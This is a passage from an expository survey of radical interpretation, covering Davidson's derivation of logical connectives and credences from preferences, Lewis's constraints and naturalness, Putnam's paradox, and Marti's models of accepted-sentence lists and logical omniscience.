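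- if they prefer s to X, they like X at least as much as s ↑ s;
- if they prefer X to s, they like s ↑ s at least as much as X.

The speaker must also prefer at least one sentence of the form s ↑ s to another. Davidson shows that if ↑ is truth-functional (the truth of the compound depends only on the truth of its parts) and preferences meet these conditions, ↑ can only mean "not both". He credits the logician Stig Kanger with showing why an earlier version failed.

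Davidson states the result without a proof, but one can check it by elimination, since two sentences have only sixteen truth-functional combinations. Eight of these make s ↑ s always true or always false, whatever s is, and the last condition excludes them. These are some of the others:

| Meaning of ↑ | s ↑ s amounts to | X amounts to | Do preferences fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| not both | not s | a tautology | yes |
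| and | s | t and u | no |
| or | s | t or u | no |
| not the first | not s | t | no |
| neither … nor | not s | a contradiction | no, if the speaker does not rank contradictions |

If ↑ meant "and", a speaker who preferred s to X would also have to like X at least as much as s, which is impossible. If it meant "not the first", nobody could consider any t worse than both s and "not s". But a house fire is worse than either rain or no rain tomorrow.

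The last row shows how much the result depends on Davidson's assumption that nobody can choose a logically false sentence. If a speaker ranked contradictions level with tautologies, "neither … nor" would also meet every condition. The interpreter must also know beforehand that ↑ is truth-functional, since connectives that aren't, such as "because", can join two sentences too. And the speaker has to like logically equivalent sentences equally, however long they are, which is a demanding requirement for a sentence as long as X.

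Still, Davidson offers a way to discover the connecting words, which Marti has to assume. This is partly because Davidson's data include preferences, which are missing from Marti's list of accepted sentences.

### From preferences to degrees of belief

Once the interpreter has found "not both", they can find "not" by looking for an expression that always produces a sentence exactly as desirable as s ↑ s. The other truth-functional connectives follow in the same way. The equation for s and "not s" then gives the speaker's credence:

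P(s) = 1 / (1 − des(s) / des(not s)).

Suppose "My sister is visiting" and "I have won the raffle" both have desirability 3 for Kurt, so he would be equally pleased to learn either. If "My sister is not visiting" has desirability −3, his credence in the visit is 1 / (1 + 1), or 0.5. If "I have not won the raffle" has desirability −0.1, his credence in winning is 1 / (1 + 30), or about 0.03. Failing to win hardly disappoints him because he did not expect to win. Even without numbers, if Kurt likes two sentences equally and prefers both to a tautology, he considers the one with the more welcome negation less likely.

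The Jeffrey–Bolker theorem does not make these credences unique, as Ada and Ben showed. Davidson thinks this is as it should be, because decision theory then allows the same sort of trade-off between probabilities and utilities that one expects between beliefs and meanings. But it weakens his reason for wanting degrees of belief in the first place. Divide the middling world from that example into two equally likely worlds, one where only s is true and one where only t is true. Let both be true at the good world and neither at the bad one:

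| Sentences true there | Ada's credence | Ben's credence |
|---|---|---|
| s and t | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| s only | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| t only | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| neither | 0.25 | 0.125 |

Ada's credence in s is 0.5, and it would still be 0.5 if she learned t. Ben's credence in s is 0.625, and it would fall to 0.6 (0.375 / 0.625) if he learned t. So Ada and Ben have exactly the same preferences, even though t has no bearing on s for Ada and is slight evidence against s for Ben. Davidson wanted degrees of belief to find out what a speaker counts as evidence for what, but preferences do not always determine this.

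Certainties are safer because Ben's credence in each world is Ada's multiplied by a positive number, so if one of them is certain of a sentence, the other is too. The interpreter can therefore rely more on a sentence like "Es regnet", of which people standing in the rain are practically certain, than on a sentence about viruses.

### From degrees of belief to meanings

At this stage the interpreter has numbers for every sentence but understands only the logical connectives. Davidson outlines the remaining steps. From patterns among the sentences the speaker considers true, the interpreter should be able to identify the words for "all" and "some" and the sign for identity. For example, someone who accepts "a = b" and "a is tall" will normally accept "b is tall". Next the interpreter looks for events that raise or lower the speaker's confidence in particular sentences. If Kurt's credence in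 a sentence is high whenever the coffee is ready and low whenever it is not, the interpreter tries "The coffee is ready" as an interpretation. Words like "this" and "now" matter a great deal here because they tie sentences to objects and times. Finally, the interpreter uses conditional probabilities to work out what the speaker counts as evidence for more theoretical sentences.

These steps differ a good deal in how well Davidson supports them:

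| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| Finding "not both" | A formal result, given truth-functionality, sufficiently varied preferences and no ranking of contradictions |
| Defining the other truth-functional connectives | Follows from "not both" |
| Deriving credences and desirabilities | Jeffrey and Bolker's theory, up to the ambiguity described above; Davidson refers to the necessary existence axioms without listing them |
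| Finding "all", "some" and identity | A sketch |
| Interpreting sentences about the surroundings | A sketch, which relies on charity |
| Interpreting theoretical sentences | A sketch |

So the unified theory does not contain a representation theorem for meaning. Such a theorem would list conditions that preferences between uninterpreted sentences meet if and only if some truth theory, together with some beliefs and desires, would produce those preferences. *Decision theory, propositional measurement, and unified interpretation* treats Davidson's account as a failed attempt and offers a different one based on the theory of measurement. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson (2021) argue more generally that the existing representation theorems cannot support radical interpretation. On their view, anyone who relies on these theorems faces three options, all of which are incompatible with the possibility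 of radical interpretation.

### Coherence, correspondence and triangulation

In later work Davidson divided charity into two principles. Under the principle of coherence, the interpreter must find the speaker largely rational, with mostly consistent beliefs and actions that make sense in light of them. Without this principle, the interpreter could not identify the logical words or use decision theory. But consistency is not enough to interpret anything else, since a speaker can be perfectly consistent whether talking about the weather or cooking.

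The principle of correspondence connects sentences with the world by having the interpreter assume that the speaker is responding to whatever the interpreter would respond to in similar circumstances. This improves on the rule that speakers are mostly right, because it allows for the speaker's history and point of view. An interpreter who stood at Kurt's window and didn't know about the sprinkler would also have thought it was raining. So an interpreter who follows the principle expects Kurt's error instead of treating it as an exception. Davidson adds some rough priorities, which he admits are hard to make exact. For example, agreement about what anyone can plainly see counts for more than agreement about what people have to infer.

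Correspondence also helps to choose among causes. When Kurt accepts "Es regnet", the causes include the rain, the light reaching his eyes and the signals in his optic nerve. Davidson uses a second person to pick one out, an idea he calls triangulation. Kurt and the interpreter react in similar ways to something, and each notices the other's reaction. Kurt's thought is about the common cause of both reactions. Davidson draws the strong conclusion that without communication there would be no fact about what anyone's beliefs are about. Eelink (2014) defends this conclusion in *Davidson on belief, truth, and the sceptic*.

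Triangulation excludes the signals in Kurt's optic nerve, which cause nothing in the interpreter, but it is less successful with causes that two people share. Ludwig imagines two people watching the news on television. Their common causes include events on the screen, in the broadcasting signal, in the newsroom and in the distant place where the news happened. The common causes alone do not determine which of these the two people are attending to, so something else must already determine it.

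### Whether the evidence is enough

In *Holism: A Shopper's Guide* (1992), Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore questioned whether radical interpretation is possible. Children learn languages and linguists decipher them, but both have more to go on than the evidence Davidson allows. A child may be born with strong expectations about what people talk about, and a linguist knows a lot about human languages and psychology. Their success does not show that anyone could interpret a language from only a record of sentences and circumstances.

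Davidson could reply that he never meant to describe children or linguists. He presents the unified theory as a conceptual exercise that shows how belief, desire and meaning depend on one another, by explaining how someone could in principle arrive at all three together. This answers the complaint that the story is unrealistic. But the exercise still has to work in principle, and he only sketches the steps that assign meanings to ordinary sentences.

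Lepore and Ludwig argue that these steps cannot succeed on the evidence Davidson allows, and the philosopher Piers Rawling agrees. One of their reasons is that the interpreter can start from very different correlations. Kurt accepts "Es regnet" when rain is falling and there is enough light to see it. An interpreter would normally treat the rain as the cause and the light as a background condition, but could also do the reverse. Someone who made such choices systematically might arrive at a very different theory of Kurt's language that fits the same evidence.

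The natural reply is that rain is what matters to people like Kurt, and the principle of correspondence relies on this, but the interpreter needs some way to know it. Ludwig points out that Davidson allows only behavioural evidence, so the interpreter cannot assume that Kurt, being human, has a mind like the interpreter's. Davidson could say that responding to shared features of the world is part of being a speaker, so the interpreter needs no separate evidence for it. But his reason for saying so is that interpretation would otherwise be impossible, and he loses that reason if interpretation fails even with the principle. An interpreter who knows a speaker's perceptual beliefs in advance avoids this difficulty, but this requires a stronger assumption.

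Davidson defended tolerating indeterminacy by comparing the choice between theories that fit all the evidence to the choice between grams and ounces. People who give the same parcel's weight in different units do not disagree. In his view, interpreters who assign different meanings need not disagree either, provided each also assigns suitably different beliefs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that he identified meaning with the structure that all the successful theories share. This is how he avoided Quine's conclusion that there are no facts about meaning.

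The comparison works well for harmless variations, such as whether a dog that wags its tail at the sound of a car believes that its master or its provider is home. It works less well for the traveller's two models of "Pui pui", in which the speaker has opposite beliefs about the weather. These models would normally predict different actions, so if the speaker put up an umbrella, the traveller would have a reason to reject one of them. If every possible action fitted both models, Davidson would conclude that they described the same facts. This conclusion depends on a premise he takes from Quine, that all the facts about meaning are available to an interpreter. Lepore and Ludwig reject the premise, and think that when rival theories fit the evidence equally well, the evidence is incomplete.

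Ludwig also argues that the comparison fails when interpreters are themselves interpreted. Numbers can represent weights in many ways because numbers have more structure than weights do, so for the comparison to hold, an interpreter's sentences would need more structure than the speaker's behaviour and language. But someone else could interpret the interpreter on the same kind of evidence, using a language no richer than the interpreter's own. Davidson could accept that everyone's words are equally indeterminate. Then the interpreter's own word "rain" would also mean only what all successful theories of the interpreter's speech have in common, and statement 3 about "Es regnet" would be less definite than it looks. How much less definite would depend on how many theories fit a speaker's preferences, and Davidson gives no way to calculate that.

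## Lewis: interpretation from all the physical facts

Davidson's interpreter works from a speaker's attitudes to sentences. Lewis (1974), in *Radical interpretation*, starts from every physical fact about the speaker, whom he calls Karl. These facts cover how Karl moves, what light and sound reach him, what each particle in his brain is doing, his whole physical history, and how he would have moved if things had gone differently. From them the interpreter has to work out:

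- Karl's beliefs and desires, described in the interpreter's language;
- the same beliefs and desires, described in Karl's language;
- the meanings of Karl's sentences, in the form of truth conditions.

Until the interpreter knows what Karl's sentences mean, the two descriptions of his attitudes are separate pieces of information. The interpreter could know that Karl believes it is raining without knowing which of his sentences expresses that belief, or know that he believes what "Pui pui" expresses without knowing what that sentence means.

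Lewis imagines an all-knowing interpreter to ask how the physical facts about a person determine the mental ones. He is not offering a practical method, since nobody could collect so many facts. He assumes that the physical facts do determine the mental ones, so two people who were physically alike in every respect, including their histories, could not differ in what they believe, want or mean. Any question about Karl's mind that the physical facts leave open therefore has no answer.

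### Six constraints

To get from physics to minds, the interpreter relies on what everyone already knows about people, for example that they tend to do what they think will get them what they want. Lewis treats such platitudes as an informal theory that defines belief, desire and meaning. Anything that more or less conforms to the theory counts as a person's system of beliefs, desires and meanings. He keeps specialist science out of the definition because it would change the subject. His constraints are six principles:

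| Principle | What it links | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Charity | physical facts and attitudes in the interpreter's language | Karl believes and desires what he ought to, given the life he has led |
| Rationalization | physical facts and attitudes in the interpreter's language | Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for his behaviour |
| Truthfulness | attitudes in the interpreter's language and meanings | Karl takes part in a convention of using his sentences truthfully |
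| Generativity | meanings only | a finite and preferably simple set of rules yields all the truth conditions |
| Manifestation | physical facts and attitudes in Karl's language | the sentences Karl is disposed to utter normally express things he strongly believes |
| Triangle | meanings and both descriptions of the attitudes | Karl's attitudes are the same in whichever language one describes them |

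Lewis's version of charity allows more for Karl's circumstances than a rule that he is mostly right. The interpreter looks for one way of learning from experience that would produce roughly the interpreter's own beliefs given the interpreter's life history, and roughly Karl's beliefs given Karl's. One set of basic values should likewise account for what each of them wants. The match is only approximate, since Karl may never have learned to distrust hasty generalizations or to like raw eel.

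Rationalization applies decision theory to bare movement. Of all the things Karl could do at a given moment, the one he does must have the highest expected utility, or tie for it. Savage's data already describe movements as choices between acts, but Lewis's data describe only the path Karl's fingers follow and the force with which they press, so the interpreter still has to discover that Karl is signing a cheque.

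Manifestation and the Triangle Principle together amount to a graded version of Marti's acceptance principle. If Karl has no reason to lie or keep quiet, he is disposed to utter a sentence when he strongly believes the proposition that the meaning function assigns to it. But with strong belief in place of Marti's belief set, the sentences Karl accepts may not form a theory. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets, he can be 99.9% sure of each ticket that it will lose, and certain that one will win. He might then assert each of the 1,000 sentences but not their conjunction.

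### Attitudes before language

In Lewis's terms, Davidson's 1973 interpreter already knows Karl's beliefs as expressed in Karl's language, and has to find out how to express them in the interpreter's own language and what Karl's sentences mean. Lewis doubts that a method built around this task is adequate, because he thinks it puts too much weight on speech as a display of belief, and too little on speech as a social practice and on the beliefs people show by what they do. Davidson's part of the problem might have many very different solutions even if the whole problem has only one.

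Lewis prefers to work in this order:

1. Find Karl's beliefs and desires from his behaviour and his life history, using Rationalization and Charity. At this stage his speech is just more behaviour to explain.
2. Find the meanings of his sentences from his beliefs and desires about speech, using Truthfulness and Generativity.
3. Use the Triangle Principle to describe his attitudes in his own language.

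Lewis therefore has to derive which sentences Karl accepts, whereas Davidson and Marti use them as evidence. Lewis's data are also broader than theirs, since they include everything Karl does besides speaking and everything that happens inside his head. But nobody will ever have all that data, while a linguist could record which sentences Karl accepts.

The second step depends on Lewis's account of convention. There are infinitely many possible meaning functions, and something about Karl and his neighbours must make one of them theirs. Lewis's answer is a convention, a regularity that people keep to because they expect others to keep to it, like driving on the left. Suppose that "Ionlay!" means that a lion is present. Then:

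1. Karl wants not to utter "Ionlay!" unless a lion is present.
2. He believes that the people he talks to want the same.
3. When he hears "Ionlay!", he believes that a lion is present.
4. He believes that the others respond in the same way.
5. He believes that they expect all this of him, or at least expect nothing to the contrary, and so on through further beliefs about beliefs.

Conditions 1 and 2 are about truthfulness in speakers, while 3 and 4 are about trust in hearers. In a 1975 paper, Lewis said that a population uses a language when its members have a convention of truthfulness and trust in it. None of the conditions mentions meaning, so an interpreter who knows what Karl and his neighbours believe and want can use the conditions to find out what "Ionlay!" means. But people have no habits concerning sentences too long to utter, so for those the interpreter has to rely on Generativity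 and extend the rules that work for the sentences people use.

### What a theorem would have to prove

Lewis accepts some indeterminacy. Sentences may divide into meaningful parts in several ways without any change in their truth conditions. It may also be that no interpretation fits Karl perfectly and several compromises are equally good, as with the confused desires of a compulsive thief. But Lewis refuses to believe that two interpretations could both fit perfectly and still disagree about beliefs, desires or truth conditions. If someone proved that his constraints allowed this, he would conclude that some constraints were missing.

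Lewis offers no proof, and he states his principles too loosely for one. Elliott (2023), in *Radical Misinterpretation*, reconstructs a more exact version from Lewis's later papers and letters. Let P be Karl's credences before a course of evidence e, and let u be the value he places on each world. After receiving e, his credences are P(w given e). The pair (P, u) fits Karl if, for every course of evidence he might receive, what he would then do has at least as much expected value as any alternative. The condition covers evidence he never gets, so Karl may be afraid of clowns because he would run away from one, even if he never meets one.

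A representation theorem for this notion of fit would place no constraint on Karl's behaviour. If u gives every world the same value, all Karl's options have the same expected value, so whatever he does is at least as good as any alternative. Describing him as caring about nothing therefore fits every possible pattern of behaviour, including random twitching.

To exclude such interpretations, Lewis later added "principles of humanity", which limit the attitudes an interpreter may assign. Some limit basic desires, so that an interpreter can't assign anyone a basic desire for a saucer of mud. Others limit which hypotheses a person finds credible before seeing any evidence. A useful theorem would have to specify which behaviour fits some *reasonable* pair (P, u), and establish that all the reasonable pairs for a given person largely agree. It would then have to establish that the convention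 of truthfulness settles the meanings. All of this requires an exact definition of "reasonable", but Lewis thought common sense was often indeterminate in unusual cases.

Lewis's refusal to accept rival perfect solutions also makes the programme hard to test. A theorem needs a fixed list of constraints, but he would respond to any proof of ambiguity by looking for another constraint. Adding one is legitimate if people already rely on it when they interpret each other, but not if the only reason to add it is that it removes the ambiguity.

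### Deviant assignments and natural properties

Williams (2016), in *Representational Scepticism*, develops an argument that Lewis had sketched against a version of his own theory. Karl sees some banknotes on the far end of a seesaw, out of reach. He hits the near end, the notes fly up and he catches them. The obvious explanation is that he wants money and thinks he lives in an ordinary world. But he might instead think that he lives in a bubble, with nothing at all beyond a few hundred miles, and want money only if that is so. Here are both explanations with some illustrative numbers:

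| World | Ordinary Karl's credence | Ordinary Karl's value | Bubble Karl's credence | Bubble Karl's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hits and gets the money, ordinary world | 0.45 | 10 | 0.05 | 0 |
| hits and gets the money, bubble world | 0.05 | 0 | 0.45 | 10 |
| does not hit and stays poor, ordinary world | 0.45 | 2 | 0.05 | 0 |
| does not hit and stays poor, bubble world | 0.05 | 0 | 0.45 | 2 |

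Jeffrey's formula gives hitting the seesaw a desirability of (0.45 · 10 + 0.05 · 0) / 0.5 = 9 on either explanation, and not hitting it a desirability of 1.8.

The same construction works for everything Karl could do. We can group the worlds into cells whose members agree on all that Karl could perceive or do. An act is then a union of cells, and its desirability depends only on the probability and average value of each cell. Swapping the credences and values of two worlds in the same cell leaves that cell's probability and average value unchanged. New evidence removes whole cells and raises the probabilities of the others in proportion, so the two explanations still give every act the same desirability, whatever Karl learns.

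Karl's speech does not help rule out bubble beliefs, because speaking is one of the things he does. If he and his neighbours all had bubble beliefs, the convention of truthfulness would give "There are distant galaxies" a meaning that is true in a bubble, perhaps that the sky looks as if there were distant galaxies. Representation theorems avoid the problem by assuming that people have preferences between all sorts of propositions. But as Williams points out, some propositions are about things nobody can choose, such as whether a fly on Alpha Centauri keels over.

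The swap depends on Jeffrey's theory. Lewis preferred causal decision theory, which evaluates an act by what it would cause rather than by what it would be evidence for. Williams shows that Lewis's sketch fails under that theory, but looks for ways to extend the argument.

Lewis responded by restricting what people can believe and desire. Some properties are more natural than others, in that the things that have them really are alike. Being green, for example, is more natural than being grue. An emerald is grue if it is green and someone has examined it before a certain date, or if it is blue and nobody has. An interpreter should assign attitudes about natural properties where possible, and so should not suppose that Karl expects unexamined emeralds to be grue. Caring about money only in worlds that stop a few hundred miles from Karl is similarly contrived. The limit on initial credences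 also counts against the bubble, since it is hardly reasonable to start out nearly certain that the rest of the universe is missing. Elliott considers naturalness only one of several factors, and not an essential one.

*Reply to Critics* (Williams 2021) gives a way to justify Lewis's naturalness constraint, which could otherwise look like something he added just to get the right answer. Williams holds that the correct interpretation of a person is the one that makes them most responsive to reasons. Unnatural properties do not explain anything, so if we interpret someone as using them to explain what they see, we make them out to be a worse reasoner.

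Imogen Dickie objects that natural properties sometimes explain no more than contrived ones. Suppose Sally sees red balls turn upwards and concludes that all red balls do, when a demon is actually hitting them at whim. Their redness doesn't explain their movement, yet Sally is surely still thinking about red balls. Williams replies that her conclusion, though false, is a good explanation of what she has seen. This seems right, because we assess people's reasoning by the evidence they have. But Anandi Hattiangadi argues that responsiveness to reasons still leaves beliefs and desires underdetermined.

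### Whether the constraint needs a language

Lewis first developed the appeal to naturalness for languages, in reply to Hilary Putnam's argument that almost any consistent theory comes out true if its words can be reinterpreted freely. Stalnaker (2004), in *Lewis on Intentionality*, doubts that the appeal works for thought. If an interpreter has a theory written in sentences, naturalness limits which properties the theory's predicates can stand for. But Lewis wants to find Karl's attitudes before his language, and behaviour has no predicates for naturalness to constrain. Lewis could apply the constraint to sentences in Karl's head, but he denied that common sense includes any claims about a language of thought.

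As a possible solution, Stalnaker considers letting an interpreter accept a set of worlds as Karl's belief set only if some theory about natural properties would pick out exactly that set. He thinks this restriction is too weak, because an interpreter can explain almost any behaviour with almost any beliefs, even uncontrived ones, by adjusting the desires.

A better reply is to make naturalness a matter of degree. The interpreter can prefer sets of worlds that have simpler definitions in terms of natural properties. The definitions would be in the interpreter's language, so Karl would not need a language of thought. This preference would count against bubble beliefs, but it would not help with the ordinary trade-off between beliefs and desires that Stalnaker has in mind.

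Stalnaker would rather add a causal constraint, so that what Karl thinks about depends partly on what causes his thoughts. Lewis resisted this because he wanted a kind of content that Karl would share with an exact duplicate in different surroundings. But he had already allowed duplicates to differ in content if they belonged to different kinds of creature. As Stalnaker says, this leaves little reason to insist that surroundings don't matter.

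### Whether Lewis needs a representation theorem

The critics Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, argue that Lewis's programme cannot start without a representation theorem. To apply Charity, the interpreter must know what Karl's evidence is evidence of and what he found likely beforehand, and these are already facts about his mind. That leaves Rationalization. The interpreter must therefore infer Karl's preferences from his behaviour and use a theorem to derive his beliefs and desires. They argue that each available theorem has at least one of these faults:

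- *It leaves too much open.* Karl may think "It will snow in Copenhagen and I will have a successful career" more likely than the same sentence about London. By Jeffrey's theorem, his preferences need not settle which he thinks more likely.
- *Real people do not meet its conditions.* Even the version of Savage's theorem with only two constant acts requires an act with the same consequence whether a meteorite soon kills everyone or humanity survives another 200,000 years.
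- *The interpreter cannot get the data.* James Joyce obtains unique credences by adding a separate ranking of propositions by likelihood, and Richard Bradley does so by adding preferences between conditionals. But no choice would show whether Karl would rather learn that if there is chicken there will be white wine, or that if there is beef there will be beer.

Elliott replies that this is not Lewis's theory. The theorems have strong conditions because they are meant to derive unique credences from preferences alone, and Lewis never claimed that preferences alone were enough.

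Elliott also doubts that choices reveal preferences so directly. Suppose Karl is cycling towards someone who is riding on the wrong side of the path. He would prefer to change lanes, then to continue, then to stop. If he discovered that he couldn't change lanes, he might conclude that the other cyclist couldn't either, and stop. An observer who saw him stop rather than continue would get his original preference between the two backwards, unless they took into account what he had just learned.

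Elliott argues that Lewis's interpreter solves for experiences, beliefs and desires together, so it does not need to identify the subject's evidence first. For example, a state that round things typically cause is a good candidate for the experience of seeing something round, but only if it also leads to the beliefs and actions expected of someone who has seen something round.

This answers the charge that the programme cannot start, but not the worry about ambiguity. Ada and Ben rank every proposition alike despite having different credences, and their rankings would still match after both learned the same evidence. In Jeffrey's theory, the desirability of A after learning e is the earlier desirability of "A and e", and they already ranked all such propositions in the same order. Considering what they would do after other courses of evidence therefore cannot distinguish them. Naturalness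 does not help either, as Hattiangadi and Stefánsson observe of such cases in general, because neither set of credences is more contrived than the other.

Lewis's best response here is to appeal to the idea that people share a way of learning from experience. Ben's credences are Ada's, tilted towards what she hopes for. If people hope for different things, an interpreter who tilted everyone's credences in this way would have to give them different starting points, which counts against the tilt. But Lewis expects people's starting points to match only approximately, so small tilts would remain possible. They would also be harder to exclude if everyone had similar hopes.

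### What the brain adds

Lewis later called his 1974 paper "too behaviouristic". In his considered view, as Elliott explains it, beliefs are inner physical states, and a state counts as a particular belief because of its typical role in creatures of the believer's kind. Karl may believe that he is a fool, even if nothing he does suggests it, because he is in the state that plays the role of this belief in most people. One must therefore interpret human beings in general before interpreting Karl.

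Pautz (2021), in *Varieties of Interpretationism about Belief and Desire*, attributes to Williams the related view that each of a person's core beliefs is a distinct inner state. Pautz objects that Sally could have a twin with the same experiences and conduct whose brain worked differently, perhaps as a network with no separate state for each belief, and that this twin would surely still have beliefs. Williams concedes this and revises his account, but he rejects Pautz's further claim that the twin must have the same beliefs as Sally however it works inside. Williams imagines a creature that matches Sally's experiences and actions by looking up each response in an enormous table, and he considers it "as dumb as a toaster". If he is right, a complete record of the sentences someone accepts would not show that they have beliefs. An interpreter would also need evidence about how they produce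 their answers, which researchers can look for inside a language model as well as in a brain.

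## What one list of accepted sentences can show

In the simplest case, an interpreter observes a speaker on one occasion and has a complete list of the sentences the speaker accepts. The interpreter knows nothing else about the speaker's beliefs or meanings. Marti first asks which lists a simple possible world model (W, B, I) can generate. If the interpreter doesn't know how the sentences are built, such models can generate every list.

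The proof needs only one world. Take any list A, and let W and B both be {w}. Let I(φ) be {w} if φ is on the list and the empty set otherwise. Then B ⊆ I(φ) exactly when φ is on the list, so the model generates A. The speaker in this model has an opinion about everything, and believes that every sentence missing from the list is false. Real speakers are rarely like this, but the interpreter can't use the list to reject the model, because without a word for "not" the interpreter can't tell disbelief from doubt.

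### When the logical words are known

If the interpreter knows which words mean "not", "and", "or" and "if", a list is interpretable if and only if it is a theory, meaning that it contains all its own logical consequences.

The list must be a theory because all the accepted sentences are true at every world in B. Everything that follows from them is therefore true at those worlds too, so the speaker accepts it. No model fits a speaker who accepts p and p → q but not q.

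The converse takes more work, because a speaker with only one world in B accepts a complete theory, and many speakers are undecided about something. Marti gives undecided speakers more worlds by building the worlds out of the speaker's own language:

1. W is the set of all complete theories in the language.
2. I(p) is the set of complete theories that contain p.
3. B is the set of complete theories that contain everything on the list A.

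A sentence is then true at a world exactly when it belongs to that complete theory. If φ is on the list, it belongs to every theory in B, so the speaker in the model accepts it. If φ is not on the list, then by Lindenbaum's lemma some complete theory contains all of A but not φ. This theory is a world in B where φ is false, so the speaker does not accept φ.

Suppose the only simple sentences are p and q, and the speaker accepts p ∨ q and its consequences but nothing more. There are four complete theories:

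| World | Simple sentences and negations it contains | Is it in B? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | p, q | yes |
| 2 | p, ¬q | yes |
| 3 | ¬p, q | yes |
| 4 | ¬p, ¬q | no |

The sentence p ∨ q is true at all three worlds in B, but p is false at world 3 and q is false at world 2. So the speaker accepts the disjunction without accepting either half of it.

The interpreter can also use the theorem to test guesses about the logical words. Quine had already suggested tests like this, including one based on the idea that anyone who accepts a conjunction should accept both parts. If a speaker accepts "Pui pui ka ling" but not "Ling", "ka" probably does not mean "and".

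### Speakers who miss consequences

People do not accept all the logical consequences of what they accept. Thirty simple sentences can be true or false in more than a billion combinations, and nobody checks them all before answering a question. Logicians use the term "logical omniscience" for the assumption that people know or believe every consequence of what they know or believe. The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka identified the problem with this assumption in 1962.

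Marti considers the condition reasonable and does not try to weaken it. If a speaker violates it systematically, the interpreter has probably misidentified the logical words. The speaker might also follow a different logic, perhaps one that tolerates contradictions, and Marti concedes that the account is of no use then. If the speaker only overlooks a consequence now and then, the interpreter would need a model of the speaker's limited reasoning ability, which the thesis does not provide. This is a gap in the account, since a single oversight makes a list uninterpretable.

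One way to relax the condition is to let speakers accept whatever they consider more likely than not. A cautious speaker, like Karl with his lottery tickets, might then accept several sentences but not their conjunction. However, a sentence is never more probable than its consequences, so speakers must still accept every tautology and everything that follows from any one sentence they accept. The relaxed condition therefore still excludes speakers who make mistakes in logic.

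Another approach draws finer distinctions than sets of worlds allow. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) describes the problem as broader than closure under implication, since in standard models people also know everything equivalent to what they know. It presents hyperintensional models, which can distinguish claims that are true at exactly the same worlds, as a natural solution.

Halpern and Pucella's *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* compares four kinds of model for agents who are not logically omniscient. In one example, an attacker cannot break a code because they cannot factor a large number, even though the factors follow from what they know.

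- A *syntactic* model contains an explicit list of the sentences the agent knows.
- In an *awareness* model, the agent knows a sentence if it is true at every world they consider possible and they are also aware of it.
- In an *algorithmic* model, the agent knows a sentence if a certain algorithm returns "yes" for it.
- In an *impossible-worlds* model, the agent may consider worlds where the laws of logic fail, so that p and ¬p might both be true.

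If we read "knows" as "accepts", every finite list of accepted sentences fits some impossible-worlds model and some awareness model, even a list containing only p and ¬p. The proof for impossible worlds uses one impossible world where exactly the sentences on the list are true. In the awareness model, the agent considers no worlds possible, so every sentence is trivially true at all the worlds the agent considers possible, and the agent is aware of exactly the sentences on the list.

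These models can therefore accommodate any speaker, but only because the modeller can copy the list into the model. Halpern and Pucella show that if the agent in an awareness or impossible-worlds model must consider at least one ordinary possible world, then the accepted sentences that are not themselves about knowledge must be consistent. A speaker can still accept p and p → q without accepting q, but cannot also accept ¬q. This is more realistic than requiring the list to be a theory, though people sometimes contradict themselves without noticing.

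To explain a speaker's omissions, the interpreter needs independent evidence of what the speaker can work out. For example, if the speaker draws a consequence that takes four steps, the hypothesis that they draw only those that take three or fewer is wrong. But the interpreter can have a good model of the speaker's reasoning and still not know what the speaker's sentences mean.

### Worlds without descriptions

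Even if the speaker reasons perfectly and the interpreter has built the model out of complete theories, the interpreter still does not know what the speaker believes. For example, p is true and q is false at world 2, but an interpreter who does not understand p and q can't tell whether it is raining there.

Marti makes the difficulty explicit by adding a second meaning function, I\*, for the interpreter's own sentences. It records what the worlds are like. Let r be the interpreter's sentence "It is raining", and suppose the speaker accepts p and its consequences but nothing more, so that B = {1, 2}. Here are three ways to describe the worlds:

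| I\*(r), the worlds where it is raining | What p means | What the speaker believes about rain |
|---|---|---|
| {1, 2} | it is raining | it is raining |
| {3, 4} | it is not raining | it is not raining |
| {1, 3} | something other than rain | no view |

All three fit the list, because the acceptance principle involves only B and I. I\*(r) could be any of the sixteen subsets of W. The theorem guarantees that a model exists for any theory, but the interpreter learns only the logical pattern of the speaker's opinions. In the earlier example, the interpreter knows that the speaker has excluded one of four combinations but cannot tell what is being combined.

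### Putnam's paradox

Marti compares this difficulty to Hilary Putnam's argument about freely reinterpreting words, known as Putnam's paradox. In *Putnam's Paradox*, Lewis (1984) reconstructs the argument from an ordinary way of introducing names. A detective introduces the name "Jack the Ripper" by saying what he did, and the name then refers to whoever did those things. This works because the detective's other words already have meanings. Lewis then supposes that all our words get their reference in this way at once, so that any interpretation that makes our whole theory of the world true counts as correct.

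Such interpretations are too easy to find. Take the theory "Mia is taller than Tom, and Tom is a dentist." Let "Mia" refer to the Moon and "Tom" to a teaspoon. Let "is taller than" stand for a relation that holds only between the Moon and that teaspoon, and let "dentist" apply only to the teaspoon. The theory is then true, whatever Mia and Tom are like. The same method works for any consistent theory if the world contains enough things, so a theory that passed every test we could devise could hardly be false. Lewis finds this conclusion incredible and infers that something besides the theory must constrain what words refer to. He credits the mathematician Max Newman with anticipating the argument in 1928.

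One might propose that "cat" refers to whatever causes people to say "cat". Putnam would reply that this is just more theory, because we can add the proposal to our other beliefs and then reinterpret "causes" and "refers" along with everything else. Lewis answers that the constraint requires cats to actually cause people to say "cat", not just that a sentence about causes be true on some interpretation. A sceptic can keep asking what the words of this answer refer to, and no reply will end the argument, but Lewis distinguishes being right from winning the argument.

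A speaker's list of accepted sentences might include one that means, in their own language, that "Pui pui" is about rain. But the interpreter does not understand that sentence either, so a longer list would not show what the sentences mean. The interpreter needs evidence that connects the sentences with the world.

Lewis preferred a constraint based on naturalness to one based on causes. The longer the chain of definitions connecting a class of things to fundamental physical properties such as mass and charge, the less natural the class is. The best interpretation balances making the speaker's theory true against choosing natural referents for the speaker's words. Lewis admitted that undetached rabbit parts seem hardly less natural than rabbits, so the constraint might not rule out Quine's example. In *Eligibility and Inscrutability*, Williams (2005) argues that the proposal is well motivated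 but has severe limitations.

Marti suggests ranking propositions by naturalness when an interpreter has incomplete data, but doubts that this would remove an indeterminacy that remains with complete data. For an interpreter with a single list, naturalness gives no reason to choose between the three descriptions in the table, because rain is not obviously more natural than dry weather or whatever else p might be about.

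### Fixing the meanings

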